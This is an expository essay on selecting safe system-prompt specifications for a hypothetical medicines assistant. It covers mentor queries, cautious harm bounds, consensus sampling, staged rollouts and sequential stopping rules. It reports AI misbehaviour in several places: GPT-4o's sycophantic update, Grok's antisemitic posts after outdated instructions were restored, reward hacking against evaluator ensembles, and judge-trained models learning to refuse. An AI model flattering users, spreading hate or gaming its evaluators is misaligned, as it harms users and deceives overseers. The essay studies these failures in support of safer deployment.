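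The agent may need to be extremely cautious. If the true world starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the second world is a tenth as likely, β must be 0.999995 to give 95% protection. The protection also ends once the mentor has let the event happen. Computing these beliefs is infeasible for rich sets of worlds, and no theorem gives a finite time by which the agent matches the mentor. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so it ignores earlier mistakes.

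Kosoy's approach seems to need the fewest questions when a selector has a few well-understood candidates. The operator of an open-ended service probably can't list the possible worlds, and would have to rely on similarity between cases instead.

### Whom to ask, and at what price

An operator may have a choice of advisers who differ in skill and cost. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, model this as a bandit problem in which the agent sees what each option produces but not how valuable it is. In each round it either uses an option or pays a teacher to compare two possible results. An earlier version, *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), gives the details. A teacher with accuracy β prefers result *i* to result *j* with probability

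$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(U_i-U_j)}}$$

where *U* is the value of a result. At β = 0 the teacher answers at random, and a high β means that the teacher nearly always picks the better result.

The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the unknown values and plans ahead to decide whether to ask for advice and whom to ask. In one experiment, it recommended conferences to someone looking for relevant papers and could ask three professors, whose accuracies were 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 20 tasks of 1,000 rounds each, it earned more reward than methods that asked for a fixed period and then stopped. When it couldn't choose which professor to ask, it typically failed to find the best conference. Charging for advice made it ask less and find the best conference more slowly, which slightly reduced its reward.

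Freedman and colleagues point out that a less accurate teacher can sometimes be more informative, because how often the teacher errs shows how much two results differ in value. A perfect teacher gives the same answer whether one result is slightly better or much better. The effect is tiny in their example, though. The professor with β = 0.01 picks the better result 50.75% of the time when the values differ by 3 and 50.25% when they differ by 1, and telling these rates apart would take tens of thousands of questions.

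They also simulated a vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were a symptom survey costing about $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a PCR test at $62. Only the algorithm both earned a high reward during the trial and identified the best vaccine. Choosing vaccines at random without testing earned a slightly higher reward during the trial but never identified which one worked.

In both experiments, the agent learned what each option led to by trying it, and the teachers only helped it judge how good the results were. A pharmacist in this role would help rank outcomes after they had happened, too late to prevent any harm. In the model, all teachers also share the same values, whereas pharmacists may disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a more useful answer.

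Standard bandit methods can also fail when asking a question reduces the agent's reward. In Jeon and Van Roy's (2024) *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, the agent loses one unit of reward for each question it asks a human, while every other action has an expected reward of at least zero. An agent using Thompson sampling never asks, because asking is never the best action in itself, and it chooses among the other actions at random forever. Asking for a fixed period and then stopping also fails, because there is always some chance that the agent settled on the wrong option.

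Their remedy is to choose actions so as to minimise the ratio

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{information gained}}$$

A burdensome question is worth asking if the answer is informative enough. Jeon and Van Roy proved that total regret grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), and in simulations with 16 options it grew roughly as √*T*. Agents that tried every option and every question 500 times before settling on one option still often missed the best one.

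For the medicines assistant, asking the pharmacist is valuable mostly because it prevents harm. If a serious harm counts as 2,000 lost helpful answers and a pharmacist's advice causes one such harm in 10,000 conversations, asking saves the equivalent of 7.8 helpful answers per conversation compared with answering under C, and 0.2 compared with answering under B. A selector that weighed these savings against the cost of the pharmacist's time would mostly send the questions for which it was considering a tailored dose. However, it would stop asking if that time became expensive enough, so the operator's limit on harm still has to be a separate rule.

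### What to ask the pharmacist

| Question | What the pharmacist has to judge | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidate should the service use? | How often each prompt will lead to harm | Nobody can read the difference between 2 and 5 harms per 10,000 from a text |
| Which candidate should answer this user? | What kind of answer the case needs | The model may not follow the chosen prompt |
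| What would you tell this user? | The facts of one case | The advice may not carry over to other users |

Asking about whole candidates helps rule out obvious dangers, and rejecting C would prevent more harm than any other single answer. Questions about particular cases are better for choosing among the remaining candidates, because a pharmacist can answer them from professional knowledge.

A pharmacist's answer also provides evidence about every candidate, not only the one in use. The operator can generate replies to the same question under A, B and C and compare all three with the pharmacist's advice, without sending any of them. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues updates its weights this way. But it counts every disagreement equally, so a needless referral would lower a candidate's weight as much as recommending an overdose. The selector would have much better evidence if the pharmacist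 also recorded how serious each difference was.

The theory requires the mentor's policy to be in the class the agent considers, but a pharmacist's judgement may not match any single candidate. The pharmacist might refer pregnant women, as A does, and give everyone else the leaflet's information, as B does. The selector could handle this by choosing a candidate separately for each group of users. Three yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user is pregnant, is a child or has kidney disease, produce eight groups, and one answer per group would settle the choice if the pharmacist were consistent. Ten such facts produce 1,024 groups. Broad groups reduce the number of questions but hide differences that matter, while narrow groups bring the pharmacist's workload back to 27 hours a day.

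### When the mentor is wrong, late or missing

Asking protects users only if the selector detects when it needs to ask. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which agents often learn to pursue something other than the coin they are supposed to collect. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask tended to do so only after the agent had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all. Similarly, if a selector's description of a question leaves out kidney disease, a kidney patient's question about painkillers looks like thousands of others, and nothing prompts the selector to ask.

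A mentor's mistakes can also spread, because the algorithm stores each answer permanently and may use it for every similar case. In the model, the mentor has one fixed policy, but a tired pharmacist may answer differently on Friday night than on Monday. An operator could have a second pharmacist check each answer before the selector stores it, which would catch isolated slips but not errors that the profession shares.

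The theory assumes that the answer arrives before the agent has to act. If a user writes at midnight and the pharmacist replies at nine, asking makes the user wait, just as candidate A does. The selector therefore needs a rule for when nobody is available. It can use the baseline, or decline unfamiliar questions as in Liaw and Plaut's mentor-free algorithm, but both can do harm here.

A bad candidate is hardest to detect when the pharmacist agrees with it. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous course of action even if they would never have taken it themselves. A pharmacist shown a well-written draft with a plausible dose might approve it without noticing that the user had mentioned another medicine. If asked for their own answer before seeing the draft, they would have to work through the case themselves. That takes longer, but it shows what the mentor would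 do, which is the kind of answer the theorems assume. But if the pharmacist would have recommended the same dangerous dose unprompted, the selector learns to recommend it too, and has no regret as the theory measures it.

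## Following several candidate specifications at once instead of picking one

The selectors described so far use one candidate for each answer. A selector can also keep a probability for every candidate and look for an answer acceptable under many of them. This is most useful when the candidates are rival readings of one instruction, because one answer can often satisfy several readings. It helps less when the candidates are prompts that contradict each other, since no answer can both leave the dose to a pharmacist, as A does, and calculate one, as C does.

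### Where the readings come from

Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a robot that has ten seconds to "reach B or reach C while avoiding A". On one reading the robot may cross A on its way to B, and on the other it must never enter A. Their program keeps several grammatical analyses of such a sentence, turns each into a logical formula, merges duplicates and scores each remaining formula. An operator can scale the scores to add up to 1, but they still measure how strongly the program supports each reading, which may differ from how likely the writer is to have meant it.

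Language models often pick one reading of an ambiguous request without telling the user. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible readings with an answer for each. These models covered more of the valid answers than baseline methods did. Such a list works well when a wrong answer is harmless. But if one of the answers is a dangerous dose, the user may take it, so the selector has to weigh the readings before it sends anything.

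### Four ways to obey an uncertain instruction

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, study a robot that is unsure which of several logical formulas describes its task. The formulas can express rules about order and time, such as "place the large plate before the small one". Let *s* be 1 if the robot's behaviour satisfies formula φ and −1 if it doesn't. The robot maximises

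$$J = \sum_{\varphi \in S} w_\varphi\, s_\varphi$$

and the four criteria differ in which formulas *S* they count and what weight *w* they give each one.

Suppose the operator tells the medicines assistant to "mention the main risk". This could mean side effects (probability 0.40), interactions with other medicines (0.35) or overdose (0.25).

| Criterion | Formulas counted | Weight of each | What the answer must mention |
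|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | The most probable one | 1 | Side effects |
| Maximum coverage | All | 1 | All three risks |
| Minimum regret | All | Its probability | All three risks |
| Chance constrained, with δ = 0.3 | The most probable ones, until their probabilities add up to at least 0.7 | Its probability | Side effects and interactions |

"Minimum regret" here means the best probability-weighted score, which is different from the regret of bandit theory.

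Maximum coverage and minimum regret select different answers when the readings conflict. Suppose "keep it simple" could mean a single sentence (probability 0.80), everyday words with an example (0.15) or a step-by-step explanation (0.05). One answer can satisfy both the second and third readings, but it won't fit in a sentence. Maximum coverage selects that answer because it satisfies two of the three readings, even though there is only a 20% chance that either is right. Minimum regret selects the single sentence.

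Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, and minimum regret when the robot has inferred them from demonstrations. A drawback of maximum coverage is that anyone can make an interpretation count more than once by writing it down again in slightly different words.

The chance-constrained criterion limits the probability that the true formula is missing from the list. The probability of disobeying that formula can be higher, because the robot may be unable to satisfy everything on the list. For example, if the side-effects and interactions readings were incompatible, the robot would satisfy the side-effects reading and have a 60% chance of being wrong, despite the 30% limit.

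### Setting a dinner table

Shah and colleagues tested three of the criteria on a robot arm that placed eight objects on a table. Two plates and a bowl had to go down in a fixed order because they were stacked. A program had inferred 25 possible formulas from 30 human demonstrations, and the true one was only the fourth most likely.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders of placing the objects |
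|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, so the robot that followed it broke that rule about half the time. On the physical arm, it broke the rule in 8 of 20 runs, while the other criteria produced no violations. Adding two more formulas removed nearly all the errors, presumably because the added formulas contained the missing rule, although none of the three was the true formula. Caution also reduced variety, and the minimum-regret robot used fewer than a third of the 6,720 permissible orders.

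All four criteria treat a formula as either satisfied or not, so a misplaced bowl counts as much as a poisoning. A selector that used minimum regret could accept an answer that satisfied specifications with a combined probability of 95% but would be disastrous under the one with the remaining 5%.

### The most cautious plausible reading

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider how to bound the harm an action might do when there are several theories, one of which is true. Averaging the theories' estimates can understate the harm if the true theory predicts more of it than the others do. Using the highest estimate is safe, but the least plausible theory could then block every action. Their compromise is to multiply each theory's estimate by its plausibility, find the theory with the highest product, and use that theory's unweighted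 estimate as the bound.

If reading *i* has probability *p*ᵢ given the data and puts the chance of harm at *h*ᵢ, the rule is

$$k = \arg\max_i\, p_i h_i, \qquad \text{bound} = h_k$$

Suppose the operator's instruction is "Never give a dose to a child". A user who mentions taking driving lessons asks how many painkillers to take. The selector has three readings of "child", and for each it estimates the chance that this user counts as a child.

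| "Child" means | Probability of the reading | Chance that the user is a child in this sense | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Under 16 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Under 18 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The products add up to about 0.03, which is the average chance of breaking the instruction. The third reading has the largest product, so the cautious bound is 0.5. If the operator accepts a chance of at most 0.1, the answer is allowed under the average but not under the bound.

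If evidence lowers the third reading's probability below 1%, its product becomes smaller than the second reading's. The third reading then no longer determines the bound, which drops from 0.5 to 0.02.

### What the theorem requires

Bengio and colleagues proved that after enough data the bound is at least as high as the true chance of harm. They proved it for theories about how data arise, which can include interpretations of a safety rule. The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. Writing *p*\* and *h*\* for its probability and its estimate of harm,

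$$p^* h_k \;\ge\; p_k h_k \;\ge\; p^* h^*$$

The first step holds because *p*\* is the highest probability, and the second because theory *k* has the highest product. Dividing by *p*\* gives *h*ₖ ≥ *h*\*.

The true theory must be among the candidates and start with a probability above zero. The data must be independent draws from one fixed source, and the theories must differ in what they predict. In the example, the data might be the operator's rulings on past answers. If no 16- or 17-year-old ever asked a question, the second and third readings would predict the same rulings, so no number of rulings would show which one is correct.

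The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. Once the true reading is the most probable, the selector could use that reading's estimate, which would be exact. The extra caution is therefore most valuable before that point, when the theorem guarantees nothing. During that period the bound can be too low, though by a factor of at most *p*ₖ/*p*\*, as the second step of the proof shows.

A selector's own choices also affect what data it sees, so the draws are rarely independent. Bengio and colleagues give another rule for this case. The selector ranks the readings from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including it. The bound is the highest estimate of harm among the readings kept. In the example, the three readings' probabilities are 1, 0.26 and 0.05 of their running totals. An α of 0.04 keeps all three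 readings and gives a bound of 0.5, while an α of 0.1 drops the third and gives a bound of 0.02.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this second bound holds at every moment, however little data there is, if α is less than δ times the true reading's starting probability. The operator would need an α below 0.0025 to have 95% protection if the reading that started at 5% is the true one.

### The exploding bandit

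Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated bandit problem with ten options. Each option had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features added to the reward, so there were 1,024 possible theories. The agent sought high rewards, but if a reward exceeded a certain threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Otherwise an episode lasted 25 rounds.

Before each choice, a guardrail removed any option whose estimated chance of explosion was above a limit. The researchers compared their two rules with the plain average over theories and with a guardrail that was given the true theory. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

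When α was near 1, the guardrail rejected few options and the agent often died. When α was near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The rule based on the highest product was about as restrictive as a very low α.

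The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious bound makes a better trade-off than averaging. It also shows that the guarantee is demanding. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% protection requires an α below about 0.00005, and at values that low the agent can do almost nothing.

With a loose limit of 0.1 per round, even the guardrail that used the true probability of harm allowed many deaths. An agent that took a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds would have a 93% chance of dying.

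### Averaging, vetoes and unanimity

A selector could instead give an answer only if it is acceptable under every candidate. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) analyses this rule for software agents that take actions such as restarting a service. Each candidate is a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities affect which others. The agent acts only if the action's estimated benefit, minus a margin of error, is above a threshold under every graph. If the true graph is included and each margin has a 5% chance of being too small, the agent takes a harmful action at most 5% of the time, however many graphs there are, because a harmful action can pass only if the true graph's margin is too small.

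If approval under any one graph were enough, each additional graph would add a chance of error. With three graphs, the operator would have to reduce each one's error rate to about 1.7% to keep the total at 5%. Rovai ran the experiments with a single graph, so they don't show how often requiring approval under every graph would block useful actions.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a rule between averaging and unanimity. It combines several models, but it needs only the probability that each one gives to an answer, so an operator could also apply it to one model under several prompts. The selector draws an answer from one of the *k* models at random. It accepts the answer with probability

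$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities for that answer}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

and otherwise draws again. After *R* failed attempts it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models, and the selector doesn't need to know which those are.

Suppose two prompts produce a dangerous dose 1% of the time and a third always does. Picking one of the three at random gives a dangerous dose 34% of the time. If *s* = 2 and all harmless answers are treated as the same, the selector accepts a dangerous draw about 3% of the time and a harmless one 75% of the time, so about 2% of the answers it sends are dangerous.

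The researchers also tested the method on three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no pictures with the hidden number across 30 prompts. When allowed one attempt, it gave no picture at all for 37% of the prompts, but when allowed four, it always gave one. With only 30 prompts, the result is still compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 12%.

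With long texts, the selector nearly always declines, because two harmless answers rarely use the same words and so the probabilities barely overlap. The choice of *s* determines how many candidates it takes to block an answer. With *s* = 1, a single bad candidate can block every answer. With *s* = 2 out of three, no single candidate can block an answer, even if it correctly recognises a danger.

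*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that consensus sampling becomes much weaker when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes excluding models that prove unreliable on a task. Excluding rival readings of an instruction in the same way carries a risk, because the reading that repeatedly conflicts with the others may be the right one.

### When caution forbids everything

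An operator can make a cautious rule useless by adding enough frightening candidate specifications. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Often the selector can do something simpler, such as asking the user with the driving lessons their age. If the answer is 19, all three readings permit a dose.

Another remedy is to judge an answer by how much danger it adds. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a guardrail that withholds an answer when

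$$\ln\frac{h_{\text{send}}}{1-h_{\text{send}}} - \ln\frac{h_{\text{withhold}}}{1-h_{\text{withhold}}} \;\ge\; \alpha$$

where *h* is the predicted chance of harm if the system sends or withholds the answer, and α is now a threshold that the operator sets. If withholding is as harmful as A's referrals, the left side is about 0.7 for B and 3.7 for C, so any threshold between those values would admit B and block C. But the measure depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two risks. A rise from 1 in a billion to 40 in a billion would also score 3.7. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding is the conservative choice and says that other cases need separate analysis, which would include services where a refusal itself does harm.

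A single absurd candidate can also act as a veto. Suppose somebody adds the reading that "child" means everyone, since everyone is somebody's child, and gives it a probability of 0.1%. Under that reading, the chance of breaking the instruction is 1 for every user, but multiplying it by the reading's probability gives only 0.001. The new reading does not change the result of the rule based on products in the example, because the third reading's product is 25 times as large.

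The rule based on α has more trouble with the absurd reading. It excludes that reading when α is just below 0.0025, which protects against a true reading that starts at 5%. The same protection for readings that start at 1% requires an α below 0.0005, and the absurd reading then stays in the set and forbids every dose. One approved dose for an adult would refute it, but other absurd readings fit any amount of past data, such as one under which all doses become forbidden next Monday. Somebody has to give those a very low probability from the start.

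### Omissions that every candidate shares

All three readings of "child" define the danger by age. If a 40-year-old with kidney disease asks for a dose, the chance of harm is zero under each reading, and so is the cautious bound. The theorem gives no protection here because the true specification isn't among the candidates.

More data may not reveal the problem. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two candidate theories, one that the coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails equally strongly. The selector forever alternates between being nearly certain of one theory and nearly certain of the other. Wrong candidates can also leave a selector stuck, as they did with Thompson sampling.

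Agreement among the candidates is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved a related result for groups of automatic judges. An error that all the judges share produces no disagreement, so nobody can detect it from their scores alone. If *J* judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation ρ, they are worth only

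$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 and a hundred are still worth less than 2.

Training experiments give similar results. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems using scores from a group of evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell with further training while the scores kept rising. Much the same had happened with a single evaluator. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt, the model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and that using several judges together doesn't prevent this.

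Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the group or further assumptions. For the medicines assistant, a pharmacist could supply that evidence, but only by reading some answers that every candidate approved. A selector that consults the pharmacist only when its candidates disagree would never send them the kidney patient's question, because the candidates agree on it.

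Harm records can also supply outside evidence, unless they leave out the same thing. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records it. While the records are complete, the data support both theories equally, and a small enough α keeps both in the set. When a harm goes unrecorded, the data start to favour the second theory, and many harms under candidate A may go unrecorded.

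## Limiting exposure through small trials, stopping rules and consent

An operator can question pharmacists and run simulations for months and still miss a harm that appears only in use, so some live testing is necessary. The operator has to decide how many people the testing affects, what will end it, and whether those people have a say.

### Releasing in stages

Software companies often give a new feature to a small share of users and enlarge the share if nothing goes wrong. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that automates this. In the paper's example, 1% of users get the feature on the first day, and 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% get it on the next four days. Until the last stage, an equally large control group keeps the old version, and a program continuously compares the two groups on measures such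 as crashes and orders. If the new version does significantly worse, the program alerts the developers, and they or the system can switch the feature off for everyone.

Crashes show up within minutes, but hospital records take four weeks to reach the operator of the medicines assistant. If candidate C followed Uber's example schedule, it would be answering everyone by the fifth day. At 1,000 conversations a day, it would seriously harm about 99 people before the first record arrived, compared with 112 if it were released to everyone at once. To give real protection, a stage has to last longer than the delay and include enough conversations to reveal the harm. One schedule that Zhao and colleagues propose meets the second requirement, since it moves to full release only when there is enough data to detect a deterioration of a size the developer has chosen.

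### A stopping rule that allows constant checking

A trial also needs a rule for when to end it. Suppose the operator ran an ordinary significance test after every conversation, each with at most a 5% chance of rejecting an acceptable candidate, and stopped the first time the candidate failed. A candidate exactly at the limit of 5 serious harms per 10,000 conversations would then have about a 14% chance of failing within the first 4,000. The 5% applies to a single test, and each additional test adds another chance of rejecting the candidate through bad luck.

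One remedy is to treat the evidence as a bet. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes it as the winnings of someone who wagers against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the candidate's harm rate is within the limit. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the rate is 40 per 10,000. After each conversation, the money changes by the ratio of the two probabilities of what happened. After *n* conversations with *k* serious harms, the bettor has

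$$E_n = \left(\frac{0.0040}{0.0005}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.9960}{0.9995}\right)^{n-k} \approx 8^k \times 0.9965^{\,n-k}$$

Each harm multiplies the money by 8, and each harmless conversation reduces it by about a third of one per cent. If the candidate is within the limit, the bettor can't expect to gain, and a result called Ville's inequality, which *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) also relies on, limits the chance of ever getting rich:

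$$\Pr\left(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

With α at 0.05, the operator stops the trial when the money reaches 20. The operator can check after every conversation, for as long as it likes, and will wrongly stop an acceptable candidate at most 5% of the time. For candidate B, the chance is under 1%.

A single harm never triggers the rule, because 8 is less than 20. A second harm triggers it if it comes within about the first 330 conversations, and a third if it comes within about 920. The deadline for each further harm is about 590 conversations later. If the operator learned of every harm immediately, it would stop C after an average of 780 conversations and three serious harms. Betting on a different harm rate would not affect the 5% guarantee, but a poor guess would make the rule slower to detect danger.

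The same method can approve a candidate if the bettor wagers against the hypothesis that the harm rate is at or above the limit. If the bettor backs a rate of 2 per 10,000, each harmless conversation multiplies the money by about 1.0003 and each harm multiplies it by 0.4. For B, the money would reach 20 after about 26,000 conversations and five serious harms on average. The fixed-size test that gave B a fair chance of passing needed 34,000 conversations, with about seven harms expected.

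*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) keeps one such running product for each candidate setting and updates it only when that setting is tried. A selector could therefore switch between specifications without invalidating the tests. But the chances of a wrong approval add up across candidates, so an operator with ten of them should wait until a candidate's product reaches 200 before approving it.

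These calculations also assume that conversations are independent. Someone who asks about the same wrong dose in five conversations may end up in hospital, even though each conversation looks harmless. Zhao and colleagues found that ignoring such links between results raised the false alarm rate on Uber's data. They corrected for this by dividing users into ten groups and measuring how much the result changed when they left out one group at a time.

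### What the delay does to the trial

Suppose the operator gives a candidate specification a fixed share of the traffic and learns of each harm four weeks after the conversation that caused it. The model then keeps answering people under that candidate for four weeks after the conversation that should have stopped the trial.

| Share of traffic | Serious harms before C stops | Time to approve B |
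|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 7 years |
| 10% | 14 | 9 months |
| 100% | 115 | 8 weeks |

None of these shares is both safe and quick. Getting the results sooner would help more than adjusting the share. If the operator learned of harms by messaging users the next day, a 10% trial of C would end after about four serious harms instead of 14. But some harms take longer to appear, and people in hospital may not answer messages.

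A stopping rule for the whole population can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of users have kidney disease and a candidate seriously harms 4% of them but nobody else. The overall rate is 4 per 10,000, which is within the limit, so the trial would probably continue. In the basic example of *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023), the average effect shows whether a treatment is harmful, but only because the treatment affects everyone alike. A separate bet for kidney patients would usually stop this trial at the second harm, after about 50 conversations with them. The operator has to know which groups to watch, and it needs a higher threshold if it runs many bets at once.

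### A fixed budget for the whole trial

A stopping rule limits false alarms but not how many people a trial may injure. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, design staged releases around such a limit. The operator sets a budget for the total loss compared with the old version, and a small allowed probability δ of exceeding it. Unlike in conservative bandit methods, time spent on the old version doesn't increase the budget.

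Each stage *t* gets its own share Δₜ of the tolerated risk, with

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\Delta_t) \le \delta$$

With five equal stages and δ at 5%, each stage is allowed about a 1% chance of using up the budget. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget remains and admits the largest group that keeps the chance within that limit, up to half of all users. If it estimates that the budget is gone, nobody else gets the new version.

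In a simplified version for the medicines assistant, the operator accepts up to five serious harms in the whole trial, and a pharmacist judges that no candidate could seriously harm more than 1 user in 100. The first stage could then include about 180 conversations, because even at that pessimistic rate the chance of six or more harms would be about 1%. If the results are good, the estimated harm rate falls and the next group can be larger. Conversations still awaiting a result have to be counted at the pessimistic rate.

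The main version of the algorithm assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve. Li, Mao and Bojinov argue that it also works for other outcomes because averages over many users follow one, but 180 conversations with one or two harms are too few for that. They also give an extension for other kinds of outcome. They count gains as well as losses, so the operator would again have to measure the budget in harms rather than helpful answers.

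A tight safety budget makes a trial less reliable for choosing among options. *A/B Tests Under a Safety Budget* (Si, Blanchet and colleagues, 2022) models an experiment with several new options that ends when its total reward has fallen a set amount below what the old version would have produced. The experimenter then picks the option with the best average, and an early end makes a wrong pick more likely. If all the options are equally noisy, the ideal division of trials gives the best option at least as large a share as it would get without a budget. In practice nobody knows at the start which option is best, so a selector can only approximate that division.

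### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI was releasing a newly trained model rather than choosing between written specifications, but its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that the company relied on much the same evidence as someone making that choice would.

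The new model's offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

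A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, and people can like an answer that is bad for them. Training had the same weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If the medicines selector learned from ratings, it would have a similar problem with C, since a worried parent is likely to rate a precise dose above a referral.

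By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Even a first stage limited to 1% of them would include five million people, so the size of a safe first stage has to be set as a number of people rather than a percentage.

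OpenAI gave no count of people harmed by the April update. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, but these concern the model generally, not the update specifically. The reported cases do not by themselves prove that the model caused the harm. Several of them followed very long conversations, which a brief A/B test could easily miss. After the update, OpenAI committed to blocking a release on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results look good.

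### Sixteen hours of old instructions

The Grok incident directly involved written instructions, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, deployed them by mistake rather than as a planned trial. Late on 7 July 2025, a software update restored outdated instructions for Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to people on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

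xAI experimented with the instructions to find the cause and identified a few lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and keep its reply engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to disregard its core values and reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls this explanation flimsy. It notes that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if evidence supported them, and attributes the problem to Musk's wish to build his own views into the model.

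Even if the instructions were only part of the cause, 16 hours were enough for serious damage. A company that releases its software in stages but lets changes to a prompt reach everyone at once has no protection against such a mistake. If the old instructions had reached only 1% of conversations, Grok would have written far fewer of these posts. But a single public post can reach millions of people, most of whom never chose to use the chatbot, so a trial can affect far more people than it has conversations.

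### Two trials on newborns

Those who limit the number of people at risk must still decide who should bear that risk. Doctors and statisticians argued about this over two trials in the 1980s, which were designed to give as few babies as possible the worse treatment. The babies had a lung condition that left too little oxygen in their blood. The new treatment, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, explains that doctors believed at least 80% of severe cases died under conventional treatment, while several hospitals reported that at least 80% survived with ECMO.

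At the University of Michigan, Robert Bartlett and colleagues assigned treatments by a simulated draw from an urn, which began with one ball for each treatment. When a baby survived, they added a ball for the treatment it had received, and when a baby died, they added one for the other treatment. Like Thompson sampling, this rule made a treatment more likely to be assigned as its record improved. The first baby received ECMO and lived, and the second received conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and the next eight draws all gave ECMO. After the planned ten babies, two more received ECMO.

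Ware and colleagues in Boston found this unconvincing, because only one baby had received conventional treatment, and that baby was the sickest in the trial. They ran a second trial, which assigned the treatments in equal numbers until four babies had died in one group. After that, every later baby would receive the other treatment.

| | Michigan | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional treatment | 1 baby, who died | 10 babies, of whom 4 died |
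| ECMO | 11 babies, who all lived | 29 babies, of whom 1 died |

Nine of the 29 Boston babies received ECMO before the fourth death under conventional treatment, and the other 20 after it.

Donald Berry, a statistician who commented on Ware's paper, thought the earlier evidence was sufficient and that it was unethical to assign any baby in Boston to conventional treatment. Some of Ware's colleagues thought random assignment should have continued even after the fourth death, because the last 20 babies had no control group. Ware calculated that by then there was at most about a 1% chance that ECMO was the worse treatment, and found further randomisation hard to defend.

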